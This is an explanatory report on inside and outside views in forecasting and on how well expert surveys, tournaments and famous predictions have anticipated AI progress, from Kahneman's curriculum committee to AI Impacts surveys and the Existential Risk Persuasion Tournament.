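# Inside and outside views in forecasting advanced AI, and how expectations of imminent change affect planning

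## What are the inside view and the outside view?

A forecaster's *timeline* for advanced AI is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by some later year. One common milestone is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though forecasters define it in different ways. Another is *transformative AI*, AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and the word can also refer to the speed of that change.

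A forecaster who takes the *inside view* works from the particular features and causal details of the case, while one who takes the *outside view* looks at how similar past cases turned out. Those past cases make up the *reference class*, and the *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred among them. Psychologists drew this distinction in the 1970s for ordinary forecasts, such as how long it takes to write a textbook.

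### The curriculum committee

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he recalls that after about a year of Friday meetings the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He asked everyone to privately write down how long it would take to hand in a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

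He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert in curriculum development, about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Fox knew of quite a few. About 40% of those that had reached a similar stage never finished. He could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox put it a little below average. The team carried on anyway and completed the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

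Fox's written estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. He knew the history of the other teams, but until Kahneman's question he had not connected it with his forecast. The members had extrapolated from the chapters they had written so far, which were easier than the rest and written when their commitment was probably at its peak. They could not have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that delayed the work. The record of earlier teams included the effects of such troubles, so a forecaster could allow for them without knowing what they would be.

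Kahneman claims only that the outside view, with a well-chosen reference class, shows roughly where the answer lies. Here it showed that two years was far too short. He calls the match between Fox's seven to ten years and the actual eight "surely a fluke", and Fox's figures came from memory.

### Correcting an intuitive estimate

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky turned the idea into a procedure in *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US Defense Department's research agency, which they published again in 1979 in a volume of studies on forecasting. The report distinguishes "singular" information, about the case itself, from "distributional" information, about outcomes in similar cases. People rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. This leads to what Kahneman and Tversky named the *planning fallacy*, in which people underestimate how long a project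 will take even when they have often seen earlier ones run late. Part of the reason is that many different mishaps, such as a late delivery, a strike or freak weather, can each delay a building's opening. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all ten is about 35%, but a planner who checks them one at a time will find each of them unlikely.

The report calls the two approaches "internal" and "external". The current names, "inside view" and "outside view", appear in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), which argues that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past.

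The correction has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class whose outcomes are known or at least open to a reasonable guess.
2. Work out the average outcome in that class and how widely outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from what is special about the case.
4. Judge how well that sort of information predicts outcomes. The measure is *r*, the correlation between predictions and results, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).
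5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, further the lower *r* is.

As a formula:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Kahneman and Tversky illustrate it with a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. The publisher thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. A rough value for *r* is then 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

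If the class average for the curriculum committee is 8.5 years (the middle of Fox's range) and the intuitive estimate is 2 years, an *r* of 0.2 gives a corrected estimate of 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5) = 7.2 years. An *r* of 0.5 gives about 5.3 years. The result depends heavily on *r*, which nobody measured for curriculum teams.

Even 7.2 years is probably too optimistic, because the average behind it covers only the teams that finished and leaves out the 40% chance of never finishing. The formula also assumes that the guess of two years is informative about this particular team. If the other teams guessed two years at the same stage, as they may well have, the guess doesn't help predict which teams will be faster. Fox's comparison is better evidence. Someone who thinks the team is slightly below average might guess 9 years, and with *r* at 0.2 the formula gives 8.6. Kahneman likewise judges the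 team's prospects slightly worse than an already grim baseline.

The same reasoning applies to ranges. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is as wide as the range for its class multiplied by √(1 − *r*²). With *r* at 0.4, that is 92% of the class's range, so moderately useful knowledge of a case hardly narrows the uncertainty. People's ranges are usually much narrower than this. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value. The true value should have fallen outside these ranges about 2% of the time, but it typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. This is *overconfidence*, and an overconfident forecast of a date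 can be too early or too late. Weather forecasters were not overconfident when predicting the next day's temperature, probably because they face the same kind of problem daily and soon learn the answer, which is practice that nobody gets at forecasting AGI.

The procedure had been used to some extent but not tested systematically when the report was written. The report also describes some problems as "essentially unique", with little or no record to consult, such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukemia. Forecasting the date of transformative AI looks very similar. Changing the question sometimes helps. For example, the costs of development projects in different technologies may not be sensibly comparable, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets may be.

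An expert might also object that the procedure will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything seen before. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but they argue that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones, which is usually not worth it. That is a good defence of the best estimate, but planning requires more. Kahneman and Tversky themselves say that decisions often depend on extreme outcomes. For those decisions, the width of the forecast range matters more than its middle.

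### Students and railways

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) measured the planning fallacy in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* by surveying 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. On average, the students expected to submit in 33.9 days, but those who finished during the study took 55.5. Only 29.7% met their own best estimate. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, the students predicted an average of 48.6 days, which was still about a week less than the finishers took.

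The students' predictions still correlated with the actual times at 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did. But their estimates were too low on average, so moving each one towards the average estimate would not have helped. A student would have done better to keep her own estimate and add the usual overrun, which was about 64% in this group.

In a later experiment, the same researchers tried to induce an outside view. They gave 123 students a computer assignment and asked when each would finish it. The first group only made a prediction. They predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how earlier assignments had gone, but was still too optimistic. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. Sixty percent of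 the third group finished within the time they had predicted, compared with 29% of the first.

This is good evidence that people use the past only when it is tied to the present task, but weaker evidence that making that connection improves the accuracy of forecasts. The typical miss was 1.9 days in the third group and 1.8 in the first. The third group's misses fell on both sides of the truth, so the bias disappeared but the errors were no smaller. The students also said that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, and this time most finished earlier than that. Buehler and colleagues point out that predictions from habit alone would have been far too pessimistic. Observers asked to predict someone else's finishing time made more use of past experience and guessed too late, so an outside view can also err on the late side.

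Governments took up the method for public works. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher at Aalborg University in Denmark, reports that road projects overran their forecast costs by 20.4% on average, bridges and tunnels by 33.8%, and rail projects by 44.7%, with no improvement over 70 years. Honest mistakes from poor data should scatter around zero, and these did not. He blames both optimism and deliberate understatement by promoters who want their project funded. His remedy is *reference class forecasting*, in which planners find a class of comparable finished projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution.

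In 2004 the UK Department for Transport began to require reference class forecasting from local authorities that applied for project funding. The figures for roads came from 172 completed projects. A road planner who would accept an even chance of going over budget had to add 15% to the estimate, and one who wanted an 80% chance of staying within it had to add 32%. For rail the additions were 40% and 57%. The first recorded use was for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2. Its promoters had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. The reviewers, the engineering firm Ove Arup, applied the rail figures to the same base and got £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. They kept the promoters' engineering estimate, an inside view, but used the reference class to estimate the overrun, much like the change of question that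 Kahneman and Tversky had suggested.

Flyvbjerg argues that when people apply both methods with equal skill, the outside view is much more likely to be realistic. He limits the claim to "most projects", which are new to the people planning them but use well-known technology. For unfamiliar technologies, the right reference class is harder to choose, and the method may not capture outcomes that have no precedent. Even for infrastructure, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), finding suitable projects with valid data is the hardest and slowest part of the job. For AI, forecasters do not agree on which past cases belong in the reference class.

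### How the terms spread

People who write about AI came to use both terms much more broadly. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) listed what he remembered people calling an outside view in hundreds of conversations. The list included reference class forecasting, trend extrapolation, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, nudging an estimate to offset a suspected bias, and distrusting a conclusion because it sounds odd. His list for "inside view" ranged from detailed causal models to trusting a few well-chosen people. Trend extrapolation and one well-known model of AI timelines were on both lists. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Inside vs. outside view* also contrasts one's own reasoning with reasoning that takes other people's conclusions into account, and a first-person with a third-person perspective.

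Trends and analogies are the easiest of these to mistake for an outside view. A forecaster who extends a curve of AI performance is using data about a single case. An outside view would require counting how often similar curves kept going. Kokotajlo credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with the point that a reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance than an analogy does. Comparing AI to the arrival of a new intelligent species may be useful, but there is no set of such arrivals to count.

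Kokotajlo wanted people to stop using both terms and instead name the method they were using. He did not object to the methods themselves. If someone says that "on the outside view" a thing is unlikely, the listener cannot tell whether the claim rests on a dataset or a gut feeling. Reference classes had earned a good reputation in experiments and forecasting tournaments, and people were extending it to methods that nobody had tested in the same way. For example, someone might say there is a bias towards some answer and shift their estimate away from it, choosing the size of the shift by intuition and ignoring biases in the other direction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class at all.

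In a review posted under the essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", and that this is no reason to give up the concepts. The reviewer thought many of the listed uses were perfectly valid, and proposed that people simply ask each other what they mean. Another reader still found the two lists useful as broad families of methods, the outside ones for finding patterns and the inside ones for finding mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice very sensible but stood by his own, and said they disagreed about how conversations go in practice. Both had only personal experience to support their views on that. The distinction between the broad families is real, but it does not show how well supported a particular forecast is. The original meaning of "outside view" is easier to check, because anyone can ask which cases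 are in the reference class, and this report uses the term only in that sense from here on.

### Evidence and narrative

The argument over words tends to hide a second distinction, between evidence and narrative. This distinction concerns how much information there is, whereas the one between inside and outside views concerns whether the information comes from the case itself or from a class of similar cases. A *narrative* is a connected story about where events are heading, which may or may not rest on facts about the case or on base rates.

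People easily merge the two contrasts because inside views so often take the form of stories. Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. Of the thoughts they voiced, 74% were about the future and only 7% were about past experience. Almost all the thoughts about the future described plans going well. One student, for example, planned to start on Tuesday and finish the rest on Wednesday. Only 3% of all thoughts were about what might go wrong. But an inside view doesn't have to be a story. An engineer who has measured the load on a bridge is also reasoning from the details of the case.

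One example in Kokotajlo's essay is a narrative presented as an inside view. A person imagines current AI systems scaled up a trillion times and can "see" them improving at various tasks while remaining unable to take over the world. This sounds like knowledge of how AI works, but it includes no measurements. Someone who imagines the same systems remaking the economy next year has no better grounds. Either person could support their prediction by showing how ability has grown with scale so far and stating what level of ability the predicted outcome would require.

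A narrative can just as easily pass for an outside view. "Hype always fades" sounds like a base rate, and so does the remark, also among Kokotajlo's examples, that talk of powerful AI "sounds like science fiction". Finding a real base rate would mean listing past technologies that attracted similar excitement or sounded similarly strange, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and counting how many came to nothing. The count might well support the sceptic, but until someone does it, the claim that hype always fades rests on whichever cases come to mind.

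## How accurate have long-range forecasts of technology and of human-level AI been?

The best-known test of expert forecasters is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasts, published in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Starting in the mid-1980s, he collected some 82,000 probability forecasts over about twenty years from 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. On a typical question, the experts divided 100% among three outcomes: things staying roughly as they were, more of something (such as economic growth), or less of it.

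This format let Tetlock compare the experts with simple rules. On average, they did about as well as a rule that gives each answer a probability of one third, and worse than rules that extrapolate from past frequencies or recent trends. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own subject than well-read outsiders. Accuracy depended more on style of reasoning. People who explained most things with one big idea, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", did worse than "foxes", who drew on many ideas. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own field.

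"Long-range" here meant several years, whereas forecasts of human-level AI have usually looked decades ahead. But forecasts of technology might do better than political ones, because politics has few trends as steady as the falling price of computing.

### Forecasts of technology in general

A forecaster's dates are biased if events mostly come later than she expected, or mostly earlier. This is a separate fault from giving ranges that are too narrow, and a record can show one without the other. She should correct bias by moving her dates and overly narrow ranges by widening them.

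*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?* (Richard Albright, 2002) reviewed one hundred technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely before the end of the century. A panel of judges found that fewer than half had occurred by then. The figure was about 80% for computers and communications and below 50% for every other field. Albright attributed the difference to the long, sustained fall in the cost of the technologies underlying computing.

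If "very likely" means a probability of about 80%, Kahn and Wiener were overconfident in every field except computing. It is harder to say whether they were biased towards early dates, because their list has a single deadline and we can only detect dates that were too early. An innovation that arrived in 2010 counts as a miss, but one that arrived in 1970 counts as a success even if they expected it decades later. We also can't tell from the list how many important innovations they failed to think of.

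Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, compared predicted dates with actual ones and found that forecasters were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Of the nine forecast attributes they tested, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates, but forecasts from experts had the highest share of events that eventually happened.

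Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They scored forecasts from the 1990s of the military technology that would exist by 2020, and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new weapons. This agrees with Albright's result for computing. Fye and colleagues also found better forecasts for computers and robots than for other technologies, though their data didn't explain why. Kott and Perconti's high score may partly reflect how the forecasts were assessed, because forecasts are often vague and an assessor who knows what happened can easily read a vague one as correct.

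Energy costs avoid that problem, since a cost is a number. In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) took six energy technologies for which experts had earlier given probability ranges for future costs. They also built forecasts from simple models that extended each technology's past cost trend, using only data available at the time, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The experts' ranges were too narrow. The models mostly avoided this error, so their ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their middle estimates were also closer to it. Yet both methods underestimated how fast costs would fall for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by policy and markets, that past trends did not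 reflect.

These retrospectives suggest that forecast ranges should be wide, and that computing forecasts are more accurate than most when a measured trend supports them. They don't show that technology generally arrives earlier or later than forecast.

### A million resolved questions

Forecasting websites have since produced enough data to compare accuracy across subjects. In October 2026, PNAS published a study of about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, where people bet on future events or submit probabilities for them. The questions covered twelve subject areas, with horizons from hours to years. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* that the forecasts were very well calibrated overall.

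The platforms' probabilities were systematically too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections, according to Avi Blizovsky's *A Study from Tel Aviv University* (2026), a Hebrew article on the science site Hayadan. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out when subjects are combined. For example, events given a 60% chance might happen 50% of the time in one subject and 70% of the time in another. With equal numbers of questions from each, 60% of the events would happen overall, and the combined record would look perfect.

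Questions about technology are usually about whether something will happen by a certain date, so probabilities that are too high would mean that forecasters expected change too soon. Meng and colleagues found the opposite error. Both results can be true, because a question about whether a company will launch a product by June is very different from one about the price of solar power in ten years. Questions that resolve within a few years also don't test how well anyone can forecast decades ahead.

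Forecasts can be well calibrated but uninformative. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, gives the example of a market that prices every team in every match at 50%. If draws are impossible, exactly half the teams win, so the market is perfectly calibrated but useless. He prefers the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and the 50% market scores 0.25. A market that gives one team a 100% chance in every match and is wrong in 1% of matches scores 0.01, although its calibration is slightly worse. Someone forecasting human-level AI could likewise be well calibrated by keeping to a broad base rate, without having any idea which decade it is likely to arrive in.

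### Simon and Minsky

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had built some of the first AI programs, made four predictions for the next ten years in a 1957 talk, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

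Simon and Newell reasoned from the details of the case. Their program Logic Theorist had recently proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. But the theorems were elementary and already known, much as the curriculum team's first chapters were the easy ones. The chess prediction came true after about forty years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The theorem prediction took nearly as long to come true, if one counts the 1996 computer proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s.

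Simon went further in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). He wrote that within twenty years machines would be technically capable of any work that a man can do. He distinguished this from what would be economic, and expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings. In 1985, machines were still far from having the technical capability he predicted. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, was less exact about timing in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967), where he expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved "within a generation". On any ordinary reading, that period ended in the 1990s. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him, so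 the 1967 book is better evidence of what he expected.

People repeat these predictions because they were bold, came from famous scientists and failed. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that AI would soon outdo radiologists has since joined them. Predictions selected this way can't show what AI researchers in general expected. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists, working in or near the field, how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces his results. The most common answer was more than fifty years, and hardly anyone said ten or less. Criticism of the field was mounting at the time, and expectations may have been higher in 1965, but Simon's twenty years was clearly not the standard view by 1972.

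By 2006 some of the field had become much more sceptical. At a conference that year at Dartmouth College, marking fifty years since the field's founding workshop, the audience voted on the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 50 said more than fifty years away and another 50 said never. Müller and Bostrom obtained these votes, which were unpublished.

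### The cluster 15 to 25 years ahead

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied AI predictions as a group in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Their collection contained 257 statements about the future of AI, made from 1950 onwards, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these dates to a single year and measured how long after the prediction it fell. More than a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Predictions that had already failed clustered in the same range, which suggested that forecasters chose it more from habit than from knowledge. A forecast of about 20 years makes the work seem important and is unlikely to be checked soon.

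Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. They also reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, traced that result to an error in how a spreadsheet was constructed and read. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The error did not affect the cluster of predictions. When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation, researchers who worked specifically on AGI expected it substantially sooner than other AI researchers did. The claim that expertise makes no difference still circulates, but the original comparison doesn't support it.

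One source of selection bias in this record is who makes public forecasts. Someone who expects human-level AI soon has more reason to write a book or give an interview about it than someone who expects it in 150 years. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and estimated that this bias makes the typical published date too early, though by less than a decade.

The second matters more and comes from timing. Until a milestone is reached, a prediction can be shown wrong only once its date has passed, so every known error is a prediction that was too early. The remark that forecasts of human-level AI "have always been too early" would therefore have been true in 1990 whether or not the forecasters were biased. Suppose a hundred forecasters in 1960 had given dates scattered evenly around the right answer, 2040. By 2000, some would have been proven too early, and the rest couldn't yet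 be judged. The failures of Simon and Minsky show that confident short-range forecasts deserved less trust than they got, but they can't establish how biased the whole group was.

### Asking researchers directly

A survey avoids some of these problems because researchers choose whom to ask and can count how many don't answer. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, assuming that science continued without major disruption.

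The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The 50% answers averaged 2081, much later than their median, because an answer could be only a little earlier than the median but centuries later, and the form accepted any year up to 5000. For the 90% question, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never".

The overall figure of 2040 for a 50% chance mostly reflects who replied. Müller and Bostrom had themselves organised or hosted the two sets of conferences, and 58% of the people invited from those groups replied, compared with 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. The conference groups received 36% of the invitations but supplied 68% of the answers. The AGI group alone made up over 40% of the sample, and its median was 2040, while the medians for the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom sensibly give a range of 2040 to 2050 in their summary.

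We cannot score these forecasts yet. High-level machine intelligence did not exist in 2022, but that is what we would expect of an event with a 10% chance of happening by then. Smaller milestones are easier to check. Müller and Bostrom also describe a survey by Baum and colleagues of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference, who gave even odds that a machine would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030. Language models were passing professional exams by 2023, so even this group of enthusiasts had been too cautious.

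### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest series of surveys began in 2016, when Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts questioned researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Its definition of high-level machine intelligence is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it requires that unaided machines be able to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition concerns what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

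| Survey | Milestone | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27–28 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| Same series, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 | 38 |
| Same series, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 24 |
| Same series, 2022 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2164 | 142 |
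| Same series, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 | 93 |

The forecast moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues also invited researchers from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, but they found no sign that this had much effect on opinion. Forecasts for specific tasks changed far less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 of them it moved later.

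The last two rows of the table are harder to explain. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet researchers expected machines to reach the occupation milestone about seventy years after the task milestone. Respondents were randomly assigned to one of the two questions, so differences between the groups do not explain the gap. Some respondents may have thought of occupations as including physical work, or may have estimated actual adoption despite the instructions. Those asked about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Grace and colleagues do not know which explanation is right.

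Another change of wording had a large effect. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities ("when will there be a 50% chance?"), and half gave probabilities for fixed years ("what is the chance within 20 years?"). The first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The published figure of 2047 gives both groups equal weight.

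Wording alone made a difference of 17 years, which is more than the widely reported 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift is still real, because Grace and colleagues used the same wording in both surveys, and even the half of respondents with the longer estimate in 2023 gave a shorter time than the combined estimate in 2022. The surveys are therefore much better evidence that researchers changed their minds than evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

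The way of combining answers adds to the uncertainty. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, giving the probability *F*ᵢ(*t*) that the milestone is reached within *t* years, and then averaged the curves:

*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)]

The headline year is the one in which *F* reaches 50%. Suppose that half the respondents are almost sure the milestone will come within 20 years, and the other half are almost sure it will take more than 100. The average curve then stays near 50% for eighty years, and the headline year can move by decades if a few respondents change their minds. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalyses the surveys and advises against quoting a single median year. Pooling the questions on tasks and occupations, he gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048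 and an 80% chance by 2103, which represents the researchers' answers more fairly than a single year such as 2047.

### Who answers, and whether the habit persists

About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom Grace's team contacted in 2023 took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey method says that, to limit the resulting bias, the team wrote individually to every author they could reach, paid respondents, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They also looked up details of people who had not replied. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Correcting for their lower response rate would bring the date forward a little. This is the only measured bias that clearly affects timing, and it makes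 the survey's date later, not earlier as people often suspect when enthusiasts answer such surveys.

The people invited were also a self-selected group, which a response rate can't show. They had all chosen careers in AI, and people who think a field has a great future are more likely to enter it. They are experts in building AI but have had no practice at forecasting its arrival. AI Impacts calls the results rough estimates.

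Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ask whether the 13-year shift was a response to evidence or the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. Their review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, comes from the research organisation RAND and was drafted by language models under human direction. The survey dates allow a partial test. If researchers always answered "in about *N* years", the expected date would move one year later every year. Between 2016 and 2023 the date instead became earlier, and its distance fell from 45 years to 24. A fixed habit would not produce this change. However, 24 years is just inside Armstrong and Sotala's cluster, so researchers may have replaced a distant date with the conventional near one. A respondent who was impressed by GPT-4 but had no way to convert that impression into a number might well have chosen about twenty years.

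### A famous open problem

One of the tasks in Grace and colleagues' survey, solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, now has a clear outcome. An example is any of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In 2023 the researchers surveyed expected AI to be able to solve such problems in 27 years, or about 2050. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median in December 2024 was about 2054. A panel of AI experts was less cautious in 2025, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025).

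On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the project's own community confirmed it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A month earlier, Todd had already counted another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as solved by OpenAI's AI in September.

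The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late, and the proof came less than two years after the forecast. The survey's definition makes the error slightly larger, because Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year of deciding to, which would be somewhat before any actual proof. Alpöge guided the work, but by his own account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end. Even if the forecast were scored on a proof with no human guidance, a date in the 2050s would probably still be much too late.

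A median that misses by this much does not by itself show that the respondents' ranges were too narrow. Someone whose even-odds date is 2054 might reasonably give a 5% chance to 2026, and events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. Not all the respondents considered the problem, because in 2023 each person saw only four of the 39 tasks, and about 250 people answered for each one. It would also be a mistake to judge the whole survey by its most striking error, as people have long judged Simon and Minsky by predictions that were too early. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home in 17 years, or about 2040, and that forecast may turn out to be too early.

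## How have forecasts of AI progress made since 2022 turned out?

Fixing a set of questions in advance and scoring all of them is a fairer test of recent forecasts than considering the Riemann hypothesis alone. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, has run two large exercises of this kind since 2022.

### The Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast answers to 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of these, 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The other 80 were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate probability forecasts in tournaments, mostly on geopolitics and economics. The institute encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to write explanations that helped others do the same. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion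 Tournament*, they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

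| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One result with a forecast probability of 2.3% could be bad luck. The superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four results at about 1 in 32,000 if the results were independent, but they were not. Improvements in the same kind of AI model lay behind all four, so anyone who misjudged those improvements would miss on every row of the table. Both groups therefore made something closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, and the superforecasters' mistake was worse.

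The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the medians were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes captured in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both subjects, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Energy forecasts have also erred in the other direction, since Meng and colleagues found that earlier forecasters had underestimated how fast costs would fall.

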